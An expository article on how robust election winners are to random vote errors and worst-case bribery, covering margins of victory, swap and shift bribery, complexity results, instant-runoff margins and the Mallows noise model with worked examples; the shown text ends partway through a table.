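# How robust election winners are to random changes and to worst-case bribery, in voting and in delegation

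## What does it mean to ask how safe an election winner is?

The robustness of an election winner is how well the victory would survive changes to the votes. Researchers measure it by finding the smallest number of changes that would unseat the winner, or by estimating how likely the winner is to still win if votes change at random. This work belongs to computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science that studies voting rules and how hard it is to compute, predict or manipulate their results.

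In the 2024 race for a seat on the North Carolina Supreme Court, Allison Riggs led Jefferson Griffin by 734 votes out of more than 5.5 million after two recounts. If 368 Riggs voters had chosen Griffin instead, he would have won by two, and no smaller number of switches would have given him the win. Griffin sought the removal of about 65,000 ballots. Removing a Riggs ballot cuts her lead by one vote, while a switch cuts it by two, so the removals would have had to take 735 more votes from Riggs than from him, a difference equal to about 1% of the disputed ballots.

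*Griffin vs. Riggs* (2025), a post on a Duke University website, estimates how likely ordinary errors are to do the same. It treats the 65,000 ballots as random draws from an evenly split electorate, so each removal is equally likely to take a vote from either candidate. The net change averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is the square root of 65,000, or about 255. A swing of 734 is 2.88 times that, and the chance of one at least that large in Griffin's favor is about 0.2%.

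The answer depends heavily on the word "ordinary". According to the same post, the Republican Party drew up the list of disputed ballots. A net loss for Riggs of more than 1,530 votes, which is six standard deviations, would almost certainly mean that the list was not a random sample. Someone who chooses which ballots to dispute can get much closer to the worst case than random selection would.

The same gap arose in *Opitz v. Wrzesnewskyj* (2012), in which the Supreme Court of Canada considered a Toronto seat won by 26 votes. Under the "magic number" test, a court annuls an election if the rejected ballots equal or outnumber the winner's lead, which assumes that every rejected ballot went to the winner. The majority called this "highly improbable" but used the test because nobody had offered a reliable statistical test that kept the ballot secret. *Canadian Election Administration Goes to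 Court* (Pal, 2012) recounts that the lower court had found 79 bad ballots among 52,794 and annulled the result. The Supreme Court restored 59 of them, which left 20 rejected ballots, fewer than the lead, so the winner kept the seat. If each of the 79 had been a coin flip between the two leading candidates, removing them all would have erased the lead about 0.2% of the time.

The court used the test again in *Sinclair-Desgagné v. Canada (Chief Electoral Officer)* (2026), over a Quebec seat won by one vote. An election official had put the wrong postal code on the return envelopes of about 40 postal voters, and one marked ballot came back to its sender uncounted (Lee, 2026, *The Supreme Court of Canada Annulled a Federal Election Riding Result*). Because the one lost ballot equalled the winner's lead, the court annulled the result without asking whom the ballot was for.

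American practice looks no more settled. *contested election*, an exercise for a statistics course, lists seven disputes from 1968 to 2004. In all seven, the invalid ballots outnumbered the lead, so the magic number test would void every result, but only four were voided. The chance that removing the invalid ballots at random would reverse the outcome does not explain which ones were voided either. The 1977 Ann Arbor mayoral result and a 1976 Maine House result were both voided. In Ann Arbor, with a lead of 1 and 20 invalid ballots, the chance of a reversal was about 41%. In Maine, with a lead of 133 and 208 invalid ballots, it was less than one in a billion.

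### Why a recorded vote can be wrong

Very close results are not that rare. Four members of the New Hampshire House won by a single vote in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) cites a list of 313 political elections decided by less than 0.1% of voters.

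A close result matters more when the recorded votes may be wrong, and Boehmer and colleagues give several reasons to think they may be. Some people vote in a rush or without enough information, and others cannot vote. Technical faults corrupt the record. Even a perfect record captures opinion on only one day, and voters change their minds afterwards, which affects how much legitimacy a narrow winner can claim.

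Recording errors can be large. In December 2026, officials in Lucas County, Ohio, announced that their certified totals had left out 2,567 early ballots. ABC News' *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted* (2026) reported that staff had saved the results to external storage while rebuilding a database and never loaded them back. The Republican candidate for a state House seat had seemed to win by 40 votes, but the new totals put the Democrat ahead.

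Smaller errors are harder to see. *On the Robustness of Winners* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a university department whose members rank the candidates for a professorship. A voter who finds two candidates nearly equal may put either one first on impulse. Another might reverse a pair near the bottom after reading the files more carefully. The ballots could easily have come out a little different without anyone cheating.

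Tampering differs from random changes because someone who wants to change the result will target the votes where a change matters most. The worst-case question naturally applies to tampering, but its answer is useful even when nobody suspects any.

### Ballots, voting rules and ties

An election consists of a set of candidates and a collection of votes. A vote can be a ranking, which lists the candidates from best to worst without ties, or an approval ballot, on which the voter marks any number of candidates as acceptable. With approval ballots, the candidate with the most marks wins. In liquid democracy, a voter may also delegate their vote to another voter.

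A voting rule takes an election and returns the winner, or a set of winners if candidates tie. The choice of rule matters a lot. *Voting Rules*, the Harvard lecture notes by Procaccia and Singh (2026), illustrates this with a five-voter example. Two voters rank the candidates a > b > c > d. The other three rank them b > c > d > a, c > b > d > a and d > b > c > a.

Plurality gives one point to each voter's first choice, and the candidate with the most points wins. With m candidates, Borda gives a voter's first choice m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last.

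Copeland scores candidates on their head-to-head contests. A candidate gains a point for each rival whom more than half the voters rank lower, and loses a point for each rival whom more than half rank higher.

Bucklin counts first choices, then adds second choices, third choices and so on until some candidate has been counted on more than half the ballots. If several candidates pass half in the same round, the one counted on the most ballots wins. In the example, nobody has a majority until second choices are added, so the count stops there.

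| Rule | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a |
| Borda (points) | 6 | 11 | 8 | 5 | b |
| Copeland (wins minus losses) | −3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | b |
| Bucklin (ballots with the candidate in the top two) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | b |

Plurality elects a, whom three of the five voters rank last.

The single transferable vote (STV), called instant runoff when there is a single seat, proceeds in rounds. Each round removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes that candidate's ballots to their next choice. In the example, b, c and d tie for last place with one first choice each. Procaccia and Singh remove b. That vote passes to c, then d drops out and c beats a by three votes to two. Removing c or d first would make b the winner. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* removes all the tied candidates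 at once, which leaves a. The same five ballots can therefore elect a, b or c, depending on how the tie is handled. Boehmer and colleagues (2022) break such ties using an order of the candidates fixed in advance, so that STV always returns exactly one winner.

### Swaps of neighboring candidates

When voters rank candidates, researchers usually measure how much an election has changed by counting swaps. A swap exchanges two candidates in neighboring places on one ballot. It is the smallest possible change to a ranking, and it can represent a voter who could have ranked two similar candidates in either order.

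The swap distance between two rankings is the smallest number of swaps that turns one into the other. It equals the number of pairs of candidates on whose order the two rankings disagree. Start from a > b > c:

- One swap leads to b > a > c or to a > c > b.
- Two swaps are the shortest way to b > c > a and to c > a > b.
- Three swaps reach the full reversal, c > b > a.

With m candidates the largest possible distance is m(m − 1)/2, which is 3 for three candidates and 45 for ten.

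The distance between two elections is the sum of the distances between each voter's old and new rankings. Suppose two voters both rank a > b > c. If one changes to b > a > c and the other to c > b > a, the distance between the old and new elections is 1 + 3 = 4.

The same number of swaps can change the scores by different amounts, depending on the voting rule and where on the ballot the swaps occur. Under plurality, swapping the top two candidates on a ballot moves a point from one to the other, while any number of swaps further down does not change the scores. Under Borda, swapping two neighbouring candidates anywhere on the ballot moves one point from one to the other.

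### Deciding and counting

"Can four swaps unseat this winner?" is a decision problem, meaning that its answer is yes or no. Researchers often phrase it as a bribery problem, in which an outsider with a limited budget pays for changes to votes. The counting variant is "How many of the elections at distance four have a different winner?" Dividing that count by the total number of elections at that distance gives the probability that one chosen uniformly at random has a different winner, which is why studies of random errors use counting. Computer scientists mark a counting variant with a # before the problem's name.

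The two versions can differ greatly in difficulty. The standard example uses matchings in a graph. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Suppose the points are three workers and three tasks, with a line between each worker and each task that worker can do. Ana and Ben can each do typing or filing, and Carla can do filing or phones. A matching is a set of lines that don't share any points, so each worker has at most one task and each task has at most one worker.

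Finding a matching that covers everyone is easy. Suppose Ana is typing and Carla is filing, which leaves Ben idle. Ben can take over the filing if Carla moves to the phones. An algorithm that keeps looking for such chains of moves always finds the largest possible matching, quickly even on big graphs.

Counting matchings is harder. The small graph has few enough to count by hand. Two matchings cover all three workers, and eight pair up exactly two of them. But if 20 workers can each do all 20 tasks, there are 20 factorial, or about 2.4 quintillion, complete matchings. That simple formula applies when every worker can do every task. For graphs where some workers can't do some tasks, nobody knows a fast general method, and theorists have good reason to think that none exists.

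Their reasons depend on classifying problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Deciding whether a graph has a matching of a given size is in P. NP is the class of decision problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not any algorithm can find one that fast.

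An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. Most researchers think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting matchings is #P-hard, even though finding one is easy.

Problem B is "at least as hard" as problem A if A reduces to B, meaning that a fast method for B would yield a fast method for A. For example, deciding whether a matching exists reduces to counting matchings, because one can count them and check whether the number is above zero. To prove that a new problem is hard, one reduces a problem already known to be hard to it. A new voting problem can be shown to be #P-hard by encoding any graph as an election so that the answer to the voting problem gives the number of matchings in the graph. Boehmer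 and colleagues use Turing reductions in their 2020 paper, which allow the method for A to use the method for B any number of times within polynomial time.

A hard problem may still be manageable when some part of the input is small, for example when an election has thousands of candidates but only seven voters. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) with respect to a quantity k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · poly(L), where L is the length of the input, poly(L) is a polynomial and f can grow arbitrarily fast. Only k can then make the running time grow faster than a polynomial. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, an algorithm with running time 2^k · n, which fits this definition, takes about a million steps, while one with running time n^k, which does not, takes 10^30.

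Clique, the problem of deciding whether a network contains k people who all know one another, is the standard example of a problem that seems to have no FPT algorithm. The obvious method tries every group of k people, which takes time on the order of n^k or more in a network of n people. W[1]-hard problems are at least as hard as Clique in the sense that Clique can be reduced to each of them with the new parameter bounded by a function of k. An FPT algorithm for any of them would imply FPT = W[1], which few theorists expect. Results that rule out such algorithms are therefore stated conditionally. For example, *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (2026) uses a reduction from Clique to show that a bribery problem under k-approval, a rule that gives one point to each of a voter's top k candidates, has no f(k) · poly(L) algorithm "unless FPT = W[1]".

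The counting version of this class is #W[1], and a #W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as counting cliques of size k with k as the parameter. Counting matchings of size k is also #W[1]-hard. So a fast method for finding matchings does not give a fast method for counting them, and no FPT algorithm is known for counting matchings of size k with k as the parameter.

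## How does worst-case bribery measure a winner's robustness?

Researchers first studied worst-case changes to votes as a form of attack. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) examines how hard it is for an outsider to work out whether a given number of bribes would be enough to make a favored candidate win. Given a list of candidates, all the votes, a favored candidate p and a number k, the problem is to decide whether p can win if at most k voters change their ballots however the briber likes. In another version, each voter has a price and k is a budget. The paper doesn't use "bribery" as an accusation, and describes bribes as "simply payments".

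Two changes turn this problem into a measure of how safe a winner is. First, the goal is to stop the current winner from winning (the destructive version) rather than to make a particular candidate win (the constructive version). Second, the budget is no longer fixed in advance. The smallest budget that achieves the goal is the winner's worst-case robustness.

### Ballots, swaps and shifts

The meaning of a bribery budget depends on what one unit of it can change. For the margin of victory, one unit changes a whole ballot. Xia's *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* defines the margin as the smallest number of voters who could change the set of winners by voting differently. Under plurality, this is about half the gap between the top two candidates. In the Riggs race, 368 switched votes would have elected Griffin, but the margin is 367 if a tie counts as a changed result.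 Most work in this field counts a tie because the original winner no longer wins alone.

In swap bribery, the briber pays for each swap of neighboring candidates in a voter's ranking. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009), in *Swap Bribery*, reasoned that a voter might agree to swap their second and third choices but refuse to rewrite the whole ballot. Each voter can have a different price for each pair of candidates. If every swap costs 1, the total cost is the swap distance between the old and new elections. They also suggested that when votes contain random mistakes, an authority could use the same model to look for the true winner by correcting as little as possible.

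Shift bribery only allows swaps that involve one particular candidate. In the constructive form the briber moves a favored candidate up, much as a campaign does when it promotes its own candidate without discussing the others. With unit prices, one unit buys one place on one ballot. Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski (2018), in *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery*, defined the destructive form, in which the briber moves the current winner down. Earlier destructive problems had changed only the goal and kept the same moves. Here that would have meant trying to defeat a candidate by moving them up, which can't work under most common rules. (It sometimes works under STV, where a higher place on a ballot can hurt.)

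Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski give a small Borda election with four ballots:

- b > a > c > d
- d > b > a > c
- d > c > a > b
- d > a > b > c

Candidate d wins with 9 points, a and b have 6 each, and c has 3. The margin of victory is 1 because changing the last ballot to a > b > c > d drops d to 6 points and raises a and b to 7. Destructive shift bribery takes two swaps, which move d down two places on the last ballot and leave d, a and b tied at 7. One swap is too few because it closes a gap by at most two points, and d leads by three. Making c a winner requires four swaps, three to lift c to the top of the last ballot and one to move c past d on the third.

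### Fifty votes against forty-nine

Boehmer and colleagues (2022) use two plurality elections to argue that counting whole ballots is too coarse. In both, 50 voters ranked candidate a first and 49 ranked candidate b first.

| Election | 50 ballots | 49 ballots |
|---|---|---|
| b second | a > b > others | b > others > a |
| b last | a > others > b | b > a > others |

The score difference and the margin of victory are 1 in both elections. When a's voters rank b second, one of them can elect b with a single swap, but when they rank b last, one of them would have to move b to the top, which takes nine swaps if there are ten candidates. Boehmer and colleagues conclude that b can win the "b last" election only if some voter changes their mind drastically.

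That is true if only one voter changes. But if two of a's voters each swapped a with their second choice, b would win by 49 votes to 48. Electing b therefore takes at least one swap in the "b second" election and at least two in the "b last" election, so the two elections are closer in worst-case robustness than the example suggests.

The elections differ more in how many swaps help b. With ten candidates, each ballot allows nine single swaps, for a total of 891. In the "b second" election, 50 of these make b the winner. In the "b last" election, none makes b the winner, 50 produce a tie, and another 49 move a point from b to a.

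### The safest possible winners

In *On Elections with Robust Winners*, Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind introduced destructive swap bribery as a way to measure how safe a winner is. They define the robustness radius as the smallest number of swaps needed to stop the winner from winning alone. They think swaps suit mistakes by voters, who are unlikely to put their favorite last by accident. For a faulty voting machine, which could garble a whole ballot, they find the margin of victory more appealing. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) adapts the robustness radius to committees.

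They also asked how large the radius can get with n voters and m candidates. If a rule always elects a candidate whom everyone ranks first, the radius is at most nm/2. Under such a rule, moving any of the winner's m − 1 rivals to the top of every ballot makes that rival win. The swaps needed for each rival, counted separately, add up to at most 1 + 2 + … + (m − 1) on a single ballot, and so to at most nm(m − 1)/2 over all ballots. The average per rival is therefore at most nm/2, and at least one rival needs no more swaps than the average.

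Borda comes close to this limit. Suppose 100 voters rank 11 candidates and all put c first. Half of them rank the other ten in one order and half in the reverse order. Then c has 1,000 points and each rival has 450. A swap that moves a rival directly past c closes the gap between them by two points, and any other swap closes it by at most one. The rival that needs the fewest swaps to tie with c still needs 460, compared with a limit of 550.

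Under plurality, the winner is much less safe with the same ballots. Two rivals are each in second place on 50 ballots, so 50 swaps are enough for a tie. The number of swaps needed rises to 90 if the ten rivals share the second places equally. Shiryaev and colleagues use the name "lidded typhoon" for the general pattern, in which the winner is at the top of every ballot and the rivals rotate below so that each appears equally often in every lower place. This arrangement is the safest for the winner, or nearly so, under many scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place.

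It isn't the safest under the Condorcet rule, which elects the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head and declares all candidates tied if nobody does. Here a rival can unseat c by passing c on just half of the ballots. An attacker will choose the half where the rival is already closest to c, so it doesn't matter how low the rival ranks on the other ballots.

Suppose six voters all rank c first, with six rivals below. In one arrangement, each rival is one place below c on one ballot, two places below on another, and so on down to six. A rival then needs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 swaps to pass c on the three ballots where it is closest to c. Shiryaev and colleagues found an arrangement in which every rival needs 7 swaps to do this. Three of the rivals are 1, 1, 5, 5, 6 and 6 places below c, and the other three are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 places below.

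In large elections, this pattern protects the winner against about nm/6 swaps, compared with about nm/8 for the lidded typhoon. Shiryaev and colleagues proved that no arrangement can protect against more than about 0.183nm swaps. The safest Condorcet winner is therefore much less safe than the safest Borda winner.

These figures describe the best case for each rule, so we can infer little from them about a typical election. Shiryaev and colleagues point out that Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka found plurality more robust than Borda when they studied random swaps in the least robust elections.

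### Which costs are easy to compute

The worst case is easy to find when the rivals can be considered one at a time. For each rival, Xia's algorithm for scoring rules sorts the ballots by how many more points they give the winner than the rival. It then rewrites them in that order, putting the rival first and the winner last, until the rival catches up. Shiryaev and colleagues give a fast method for the same rules and the Condorcet rule when changes are counted in swaps.

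Making a chosen candidate win is often harder, because that candidate has to catch up with every rival. Elkind and colleagues proved that constructive shift bribery under Borda is NP-complete. They built elections in which every rival has to lose a point. Each affordable ballot ranks the favored candidate just below three rivals, and the budget covers only a third as many ballots as there are rivals. The briber therefore has to choose ballots whose groups of three include each rival exactly once. Deciding whether such ballots exist is exact cover by 3-sets, a well-known NP-complete problem.

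The table combines results from Xia and from Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski. "Easy" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means NP-hard. Maximin scores each candidate by their worst head-to-head result. Xia uses a simplified version of Bucklin in which candidates tie if they pass half the votes in the same round.

| Rule | Margin of victory | Destructive shift bribery | Constructive shift bribery |
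|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy | easy |
| Borda | easy | easy | hard |
| Bucklin | easy | easy | easy |
| Maximin | hard | easy | hard |
| Copeland | hard | hard | hard |

For maximin, the difficulty of the bribery problem depends on what counts as one change. Moving the winner down a ballot doesn't affect the contests among the other candidates, but rewriting the whole ballot can affect all of them.

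Some hard cases are manageable in practice. If the margin k under Copeland or maximin is small, a computer can try every set of k ballots. With 1,000 ballots, this is feasible for k = 3, which gives about 166 million sets, but infeasible for k = 10. Xia also gives a fast algorithm for maximin whose answer is at most twice the true margin.

STV is harder in theory. Xia proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing one ballot could change the winner. The problem is also NP-complete for ranked pairs, a rule that builds a ranking from the head-to-head results, starting with the most lopsided ones.

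### Margins under instant runoff

A single early elimination can change the rest of an instant-runoff count. Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, illustrate this with an election of 86 ballots:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A > C > B > D |
| 21 | B > C > A > D |
| 20 | C > A > others |
| 5 | D > B > C > A |

D drops out first and D's ballots pass to B, which leaves C in last place with 20. C's ballots then go to A, who beats B by 60 to 26. Changing three ballots is enough to make A lose, although the last-round margin suggests it would take 17. If three of D's five voters rank C second instead of B, then B and C tie at 23 once D is out. If the tie-break removes B, all 23 of B's ballots pass to C, who beats A by 46 to 40.

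In the 2011 election for the seat of Balmain in New South Wales, the Greens beat the Liberals by 2,477 votes in the last round, so changing 1,239 ballots would have reversed the result. But the Greens had survived the previous round by only 775 votes over Labor, so changing 388 ballots there would have eliminated them. Many places order an automatic recount when the last-round margin is small, and Blom and colleagues warn that this rule will miss some elections that need a recount.

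One can find the true margin by considering every possible order of elimination and calculating the fewest ballot changes needed to produce each one. *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections* (Magrino, Rivest and Shen, 2011) made this practical by skipping orders that could not give a smaller margin than the smallest found so far. Blom and colleagues report that this method took several hundred seconds on 24 of 25 American elections and failed to finish the other within 12 hours. With a better way to rule out whole groups of orders, they solved all 25 in under two seconds each.

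More recent work covers larger contests. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) analyzes 110 American ranked-choice elections, some with as many as 30 candidates, after removing candidates who could not realistically affect the result. It counts ballots added rather than ballots changed. For each candidate within reach of winning, the plan that needed the fewest added ballots was always to add ballots for that candidate, never for a weak rival who might eliminate a strong one. Exact margins are harder to find when STV fills several seats, so *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (2025) computes a lower bound on the margin instead. *How to Tamper with a Parliament* (2026) studies how many votes someone would have to change across many districts to limit a party to a given number of seats.

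### Estimating a margin from a sample

All of these methods need every ballot, which a pollster doesn't have. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (Dey and Narahari, 2015) shows that the margin can be estimated from a random sample whose size doesn't depend on the number of voters. For plurality, (12/ε²) · ln(2/δ) ballots are enough to estimate the margin to within a fraction ε of the electorate, with error probability at most δ. For ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, that is about 6,400 ballots. (Dey and Narahari give 3,600, but their formula gives that number for 90% confidence.) Sampling also works for maximin and Copeland, with looser guarantees, even though computing their exact margins is NP-hard.

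An error of 10% of the electorate is large, however. In the Riggs race it would be about 550,000 votes, while the true margin was 368. Reducing the error to 0.1% would take a sample of about 64 million, more than ten times the number of ballots in that race.

Xia's results suggest when sampling will be useful. Suppose the voters' rankings are independent random draws from a distribution in which every ranking is possible. For all the rules in Xia's study, the margin in a large election is then very likely to be proportional either to the number of voters or to its square root. Sampling can easily detect a margin proportional to the number of voters. But with a million voters the square root is only 1,000, and a sample will usually be too imprecise to measure a margin of that size.

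### Is it good or bad if the cost is hard to compute?

Much of the early research treated computational hardness as protection against bribery. If finding a successful set of bribes takes too much computation, an attacker "may give up doing so", as *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (2012) describes the idea.

The same hardness is an obstacle for auditors. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the electronic record. They need a larger sample when the margin is small, so they have to know the margin first. *Risk-limiting Audits and the Margin of Victory in Nonplurality Elections* (Sarwate, Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) developed such audits for Borda, instant runoff and other rules. *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Rivest, Shen and Xia, 2011) proposed ease of auditing as a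 criterion for choosing a voting rule.

The auditors seem to be right. NP-hardness means only that the problem is difficult for some elections, and Blom and colleagues solved it in under two seconds per real election for instant runoff, one of the hardest rules in theory. Elkind and colleagues had already acknowledged that NP-hardness might not be enough protection against dishonest behavior. Xia points out another difficulty for bribers, who usually know only some of the votes, while an auditor has the complete electronic record.

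Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski suggest that a low bribery cost could be a sign of tampering. This is weak evidence on its own, because every close election has a low bribery cost, including honest ones.

### Does it matter how many ways there are to lose?

The main objection to worst-case measures is that they don't depend on how many different changes would unseat the winner. Boehmer and colleagues (2022) note that the margin of victory is the same whether only one particular voter could change the result or many could. Swap counts have the same problem. If 49 of a's 50 voters in the "b second" election move b to last place, only one of the 891 possible swaps elects b, down from 50. This makes a much safer against random errors, but the worst-case measure is still one swap.

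But an attacker needs only one swap that works, and someone who can read the ballots will find it among the 890 that don't. A systematic fault can also be much worse than random error, even though nobody is choosing which ballots to change. If a machine keeps recording a's votes as b's, every error favors b, so the errors don't cancel out.

The margin of victory, the smallest number of changed ballots that could change the winner, also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what caused the errors. If the margin is 368 and officials know that a fault affected at most 200 ballots, the result stands, whichever ballots they were. If the fault affected 400 ballots, the result could be wrong, but the margin doesn't show how likely that is.

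## How is robustness to random changes defined, and why is it a counting problem?

To calculate how likely a given number of errors is to change the result, we need to know how many of the possible sets of that many errors would unseat the winner.

For ranked ballots, researchers fix a number of swaps r and consider every election that lies exactly r swaps away from the real one. Q(r) is the share of those elections in which a given candidate c wins:

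Q(r) = W(r) / N(r)

N(r) is the number of elections at swap distance r, and W(r) is the number of those that c wins. If errors make every election at that distance equally likely, c's probability of winning is Q(r) = W(r)/N(r).

The numerator W(r) is the answer to #Swap-Bribery, the counting variant of swap bribery, when every swap costs 1 and the briber must spend exactly r. The worst-case robustness is the smallest r at which Q(r) for the original winner drops below 1.

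Boehmer and colleagues (2022) treat each race of the 2007 Formula 1 season as a ballot that ranks the drivers by finishing position. Kimi Räikkönen won the title by one point. He is not a winner in 20 of the 357 elections at swap distance 1, so Q(1) is 337/357, or about 94%. One swap can change the winner because first place earned 10 points and second place 8, so exchanging the top two finishers in a race changes the gap between them by four points.

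### Why one half of the fraction is easy

N(r) depends only on the number of voters and candidates, and Boehmer and colleagues (2020) compute it one ballot at a time. A ranking of three candidates has 1, 2, 2 and 1 rankings at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3. Two ballots can reach a total distance of 2 with both swaps on the first ballot (1 × 2 ways), one on each (2 × 2) or both on the second (2 × 1), which gives 8 elections. The same sum is repeated for each further ballot, and a computer does this quickly even for large elections.

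W(r) has no such shortcut in general, because the winner depends on all the ballots together. Listing the elections also soon becomes impossible. With 100 voters and 10 candidates, 900 elections are one swap away and 405,350 are two swaps away. Boehmer and colleagues proved that #Swap-Bribery is #P-hard even under plurality, so they estimate Q(r) from random samples.

### Five voters, counted in full

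Small elections can be counted by hand. In the example below, which is an original calculation, five voters rank three candidates under plurality.

| | Ballots for a | Ballots for b |
|---|---|---|
| Election 1 | a > b > c (two), a > c > b (one) | b > c > a (two) |
| Election 2 | a > c > b (three) | b > a > c (two) |

In both elections, a has 3 votes, b has 2 and c has none, and the margin of victory is 1. A candidate who ties for first place counts as a winner here.

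Each ballot allows two swaps, so ten elections lie at distance 1:

| Election | Swap | Ballots | New scores of a, b, c | Does a lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c to b > a > c | 2 | 2, 3, 0 | yes |
| 1 | a > b > c to a > c > b | 2 | 3, 2, 0 | no |
| 1 | a > c > b to c > a > b | 1 | 2, 2, 1 | no, tie |
| 1 | a > c > b to a > b > c | 1 | 3, 2, 0 | no |
| 1 | b > c > a to c > b > a | 2 | 3, 1, 1 | no |
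| 1 | b > c > a to b > a > c | 2 | 3, 2, 0 | no |
| 2 | a > c > b to c > a > b | 3 | 2, 2, 1 | no, tie |
| 2 | a > c > b to a > b > c | 3 | 3, 2, 0 | no |
| 2 | b > a > c to a > b > c | 2 | 4, 1, 0 | no |
| 2 | b > a > c to b > c > a | 2 | 3, 2, 0 | no |

One random swap therefore unseats a in 2 of 10 cases in Election 1 and in none in Election 2. The voters who put a first in Election 2 all rank b last, so a single swap can move their vote only to c.

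Fifty elections lie at distance 2. Ten of them change one ballot by two swaps, and the other 40 change two ballots by one swap each. Candidate a loses in these:

| Election | Change | Elections in which a loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c becomes b > c > a | 2 |
| 1 | a > c > b becomes b > a > c | 1 |
| 1 | both a > b > c ballots change, and at least one puts b first | 3 |
| 1 | one a > b > c ballot puts b first, and the a > c > b ballot changes in either way | 4 |
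| 1 | one a > b > c ballot puts b first, and one b > c > a ballot becomes b > a > c | 4 |
| 2 | a > c > b becomes b > a > c | 3 |
| 2 | two a > c > b ballots both put c first | 3 |

That is 14 of 50 in Election 1 and 6 of 50 in Election 2. Unseating a takes at least 1 swap in Election 1 and at least 2 in Election 2, so here a's win is safer in Election 2 by both measures. The scores and the margin of victory are the same in both elections.

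Making two random swaps one after the other would not give quite the same probabilities. There are 100 sequences of two swaps. Ten undo the first swap and return to the original election, ten change a single ballot twice, and 80 change two different ballots. Those 80 lead to only 40 elections, because the order of the swaps doesn't matter. Each of these 40 elections would therefore be twice as likely as each election in which one ballot changes twice, when all should be equally likely. To avoid this, Boehmer and colleagues (2020) first draw how many swaps each ballot gets, with the right probabilities, and then draw a ranking at that distance.

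### How much depends on ties

The contrast between 2 in 10 and 0 in 10 comes from the treatment of ties. If candidate a has to win alone, then in both elections a fails to do so after one random swap in 3 of 10 cases, and the worst-case robustness is 1. A difference appears only at distance 2, where a fails to win alone in 27 of 50 cases in Election 1 and 21 of 50 in Election 2. Ties are common with five voters but matter much less with thousands.

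Hogrebe (2022), in *From Elections to Tournaments*, points out that counting ties as wins can also make the candidates' winning probabilities add up to more than one, since one tied election counts for several candidates. If only sole winners count, the sum can fall below one. Breaking ties at random or by a fixed order of the candidates makes the sum exactly one.

### The Mallows noise model

Q(r) applies to a known number of accidental swaps, r, but that number is usually unknown. Boehmer and colleagues (2020) note that an estimate of how likely each number of swaps is would be enough to calculate each candidate's overall chance of winning. The calculation averages the values of Q(r), weighting each by the estimated probability of r swaps.

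The Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, supplies such weights. It replaces a voter's ranking with a random one, and a ranking at swap distance d from the original has probability

φ^d / Z

The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 0 the ballot never changes, and at φ = 1 every ranking is equally likely. In between, each further swap multiplies the probability by φ, so small changes are more likely than large ones. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With m candidates it is

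Z = 1 · (1 + φ) · (1 + φ + φ²) · … · (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1))

Suppose a voter ranks a > b > c and φ is 0.5. Then Z is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. The ballot stays unchanged with probability about 38%. Each of the two rankings one swap away has probability about 19%, each of the two rankings two swaps away has 9.5%, and the full reversal has 5%.

Z is a product because one can build the new ranking by inserting the candidates one at a time, in the voter's original order. The first candidate has only one place to go. The second goes below the first with weight 1 or above it with weight φ. The third can pass none, one or both of the others, with weights 1, φ and φ². Inserting candidates this way is also a fast way to draw a random ballot.

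Researchers use the model for two purposes that are easy to confuse. They generate a whole electorate by drawing every ballot around one central ranking, as if all the voters held the same view with some variation. They measure how robust a winner is by drawing each voter's new ballot around that voter's original ballot.

### From Q(r) to P(φ)

P(φ) is the probability that candidate c is a winner after the Mallows model has replaced every ballot. It is an average of the values of Q(r), and the derivation takes three steps.

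The model changes each of the n ballots independently, so the probability of a whole new election is the product of n terms of the form φ^d / Z. Because the exponents add, an election at total distance r from the original has probability φ^r / Z^n (Baumeister and Hogrebe, 2020, *Complexity of Election Evaluation and Probabilistic Robustness*).

All elections at distance r have the same probability, φ^r / Z^n. Candidate c wins W(r) = Q(r) · N(r) of them, so together they contribute Q(r) · N(r) · φ^r / Z^n to the probability that c wins.

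Adding up the contributions of all distances gives

P(φ) = Σ Q(r) · N(r) · φ^r / Z^n

Each weight N(r) · φ^r / Z^n is the probability that the noise moves the election by exactly r swaps, so the weights add up to 1.

In the five-voter example, φ = 0.1 gives an average of almost exactly one swap in the whole election. The table extends the earlier calculation to distance 7, of a possible 15. The last two columns show the number of elections in which a is a winner.

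| r | N(r) | Weight at φ = 0.1 | Election 1 | Election 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36.8% | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| 1 | 10 | 36.8% | 8 (80%) | 10 (100%) |
| 2 | 50 | 18.4% | 36 (72%) | 44 (88%) |
| 3 | 165 | 6.1% | 111 (67%) | 128 (78%) |
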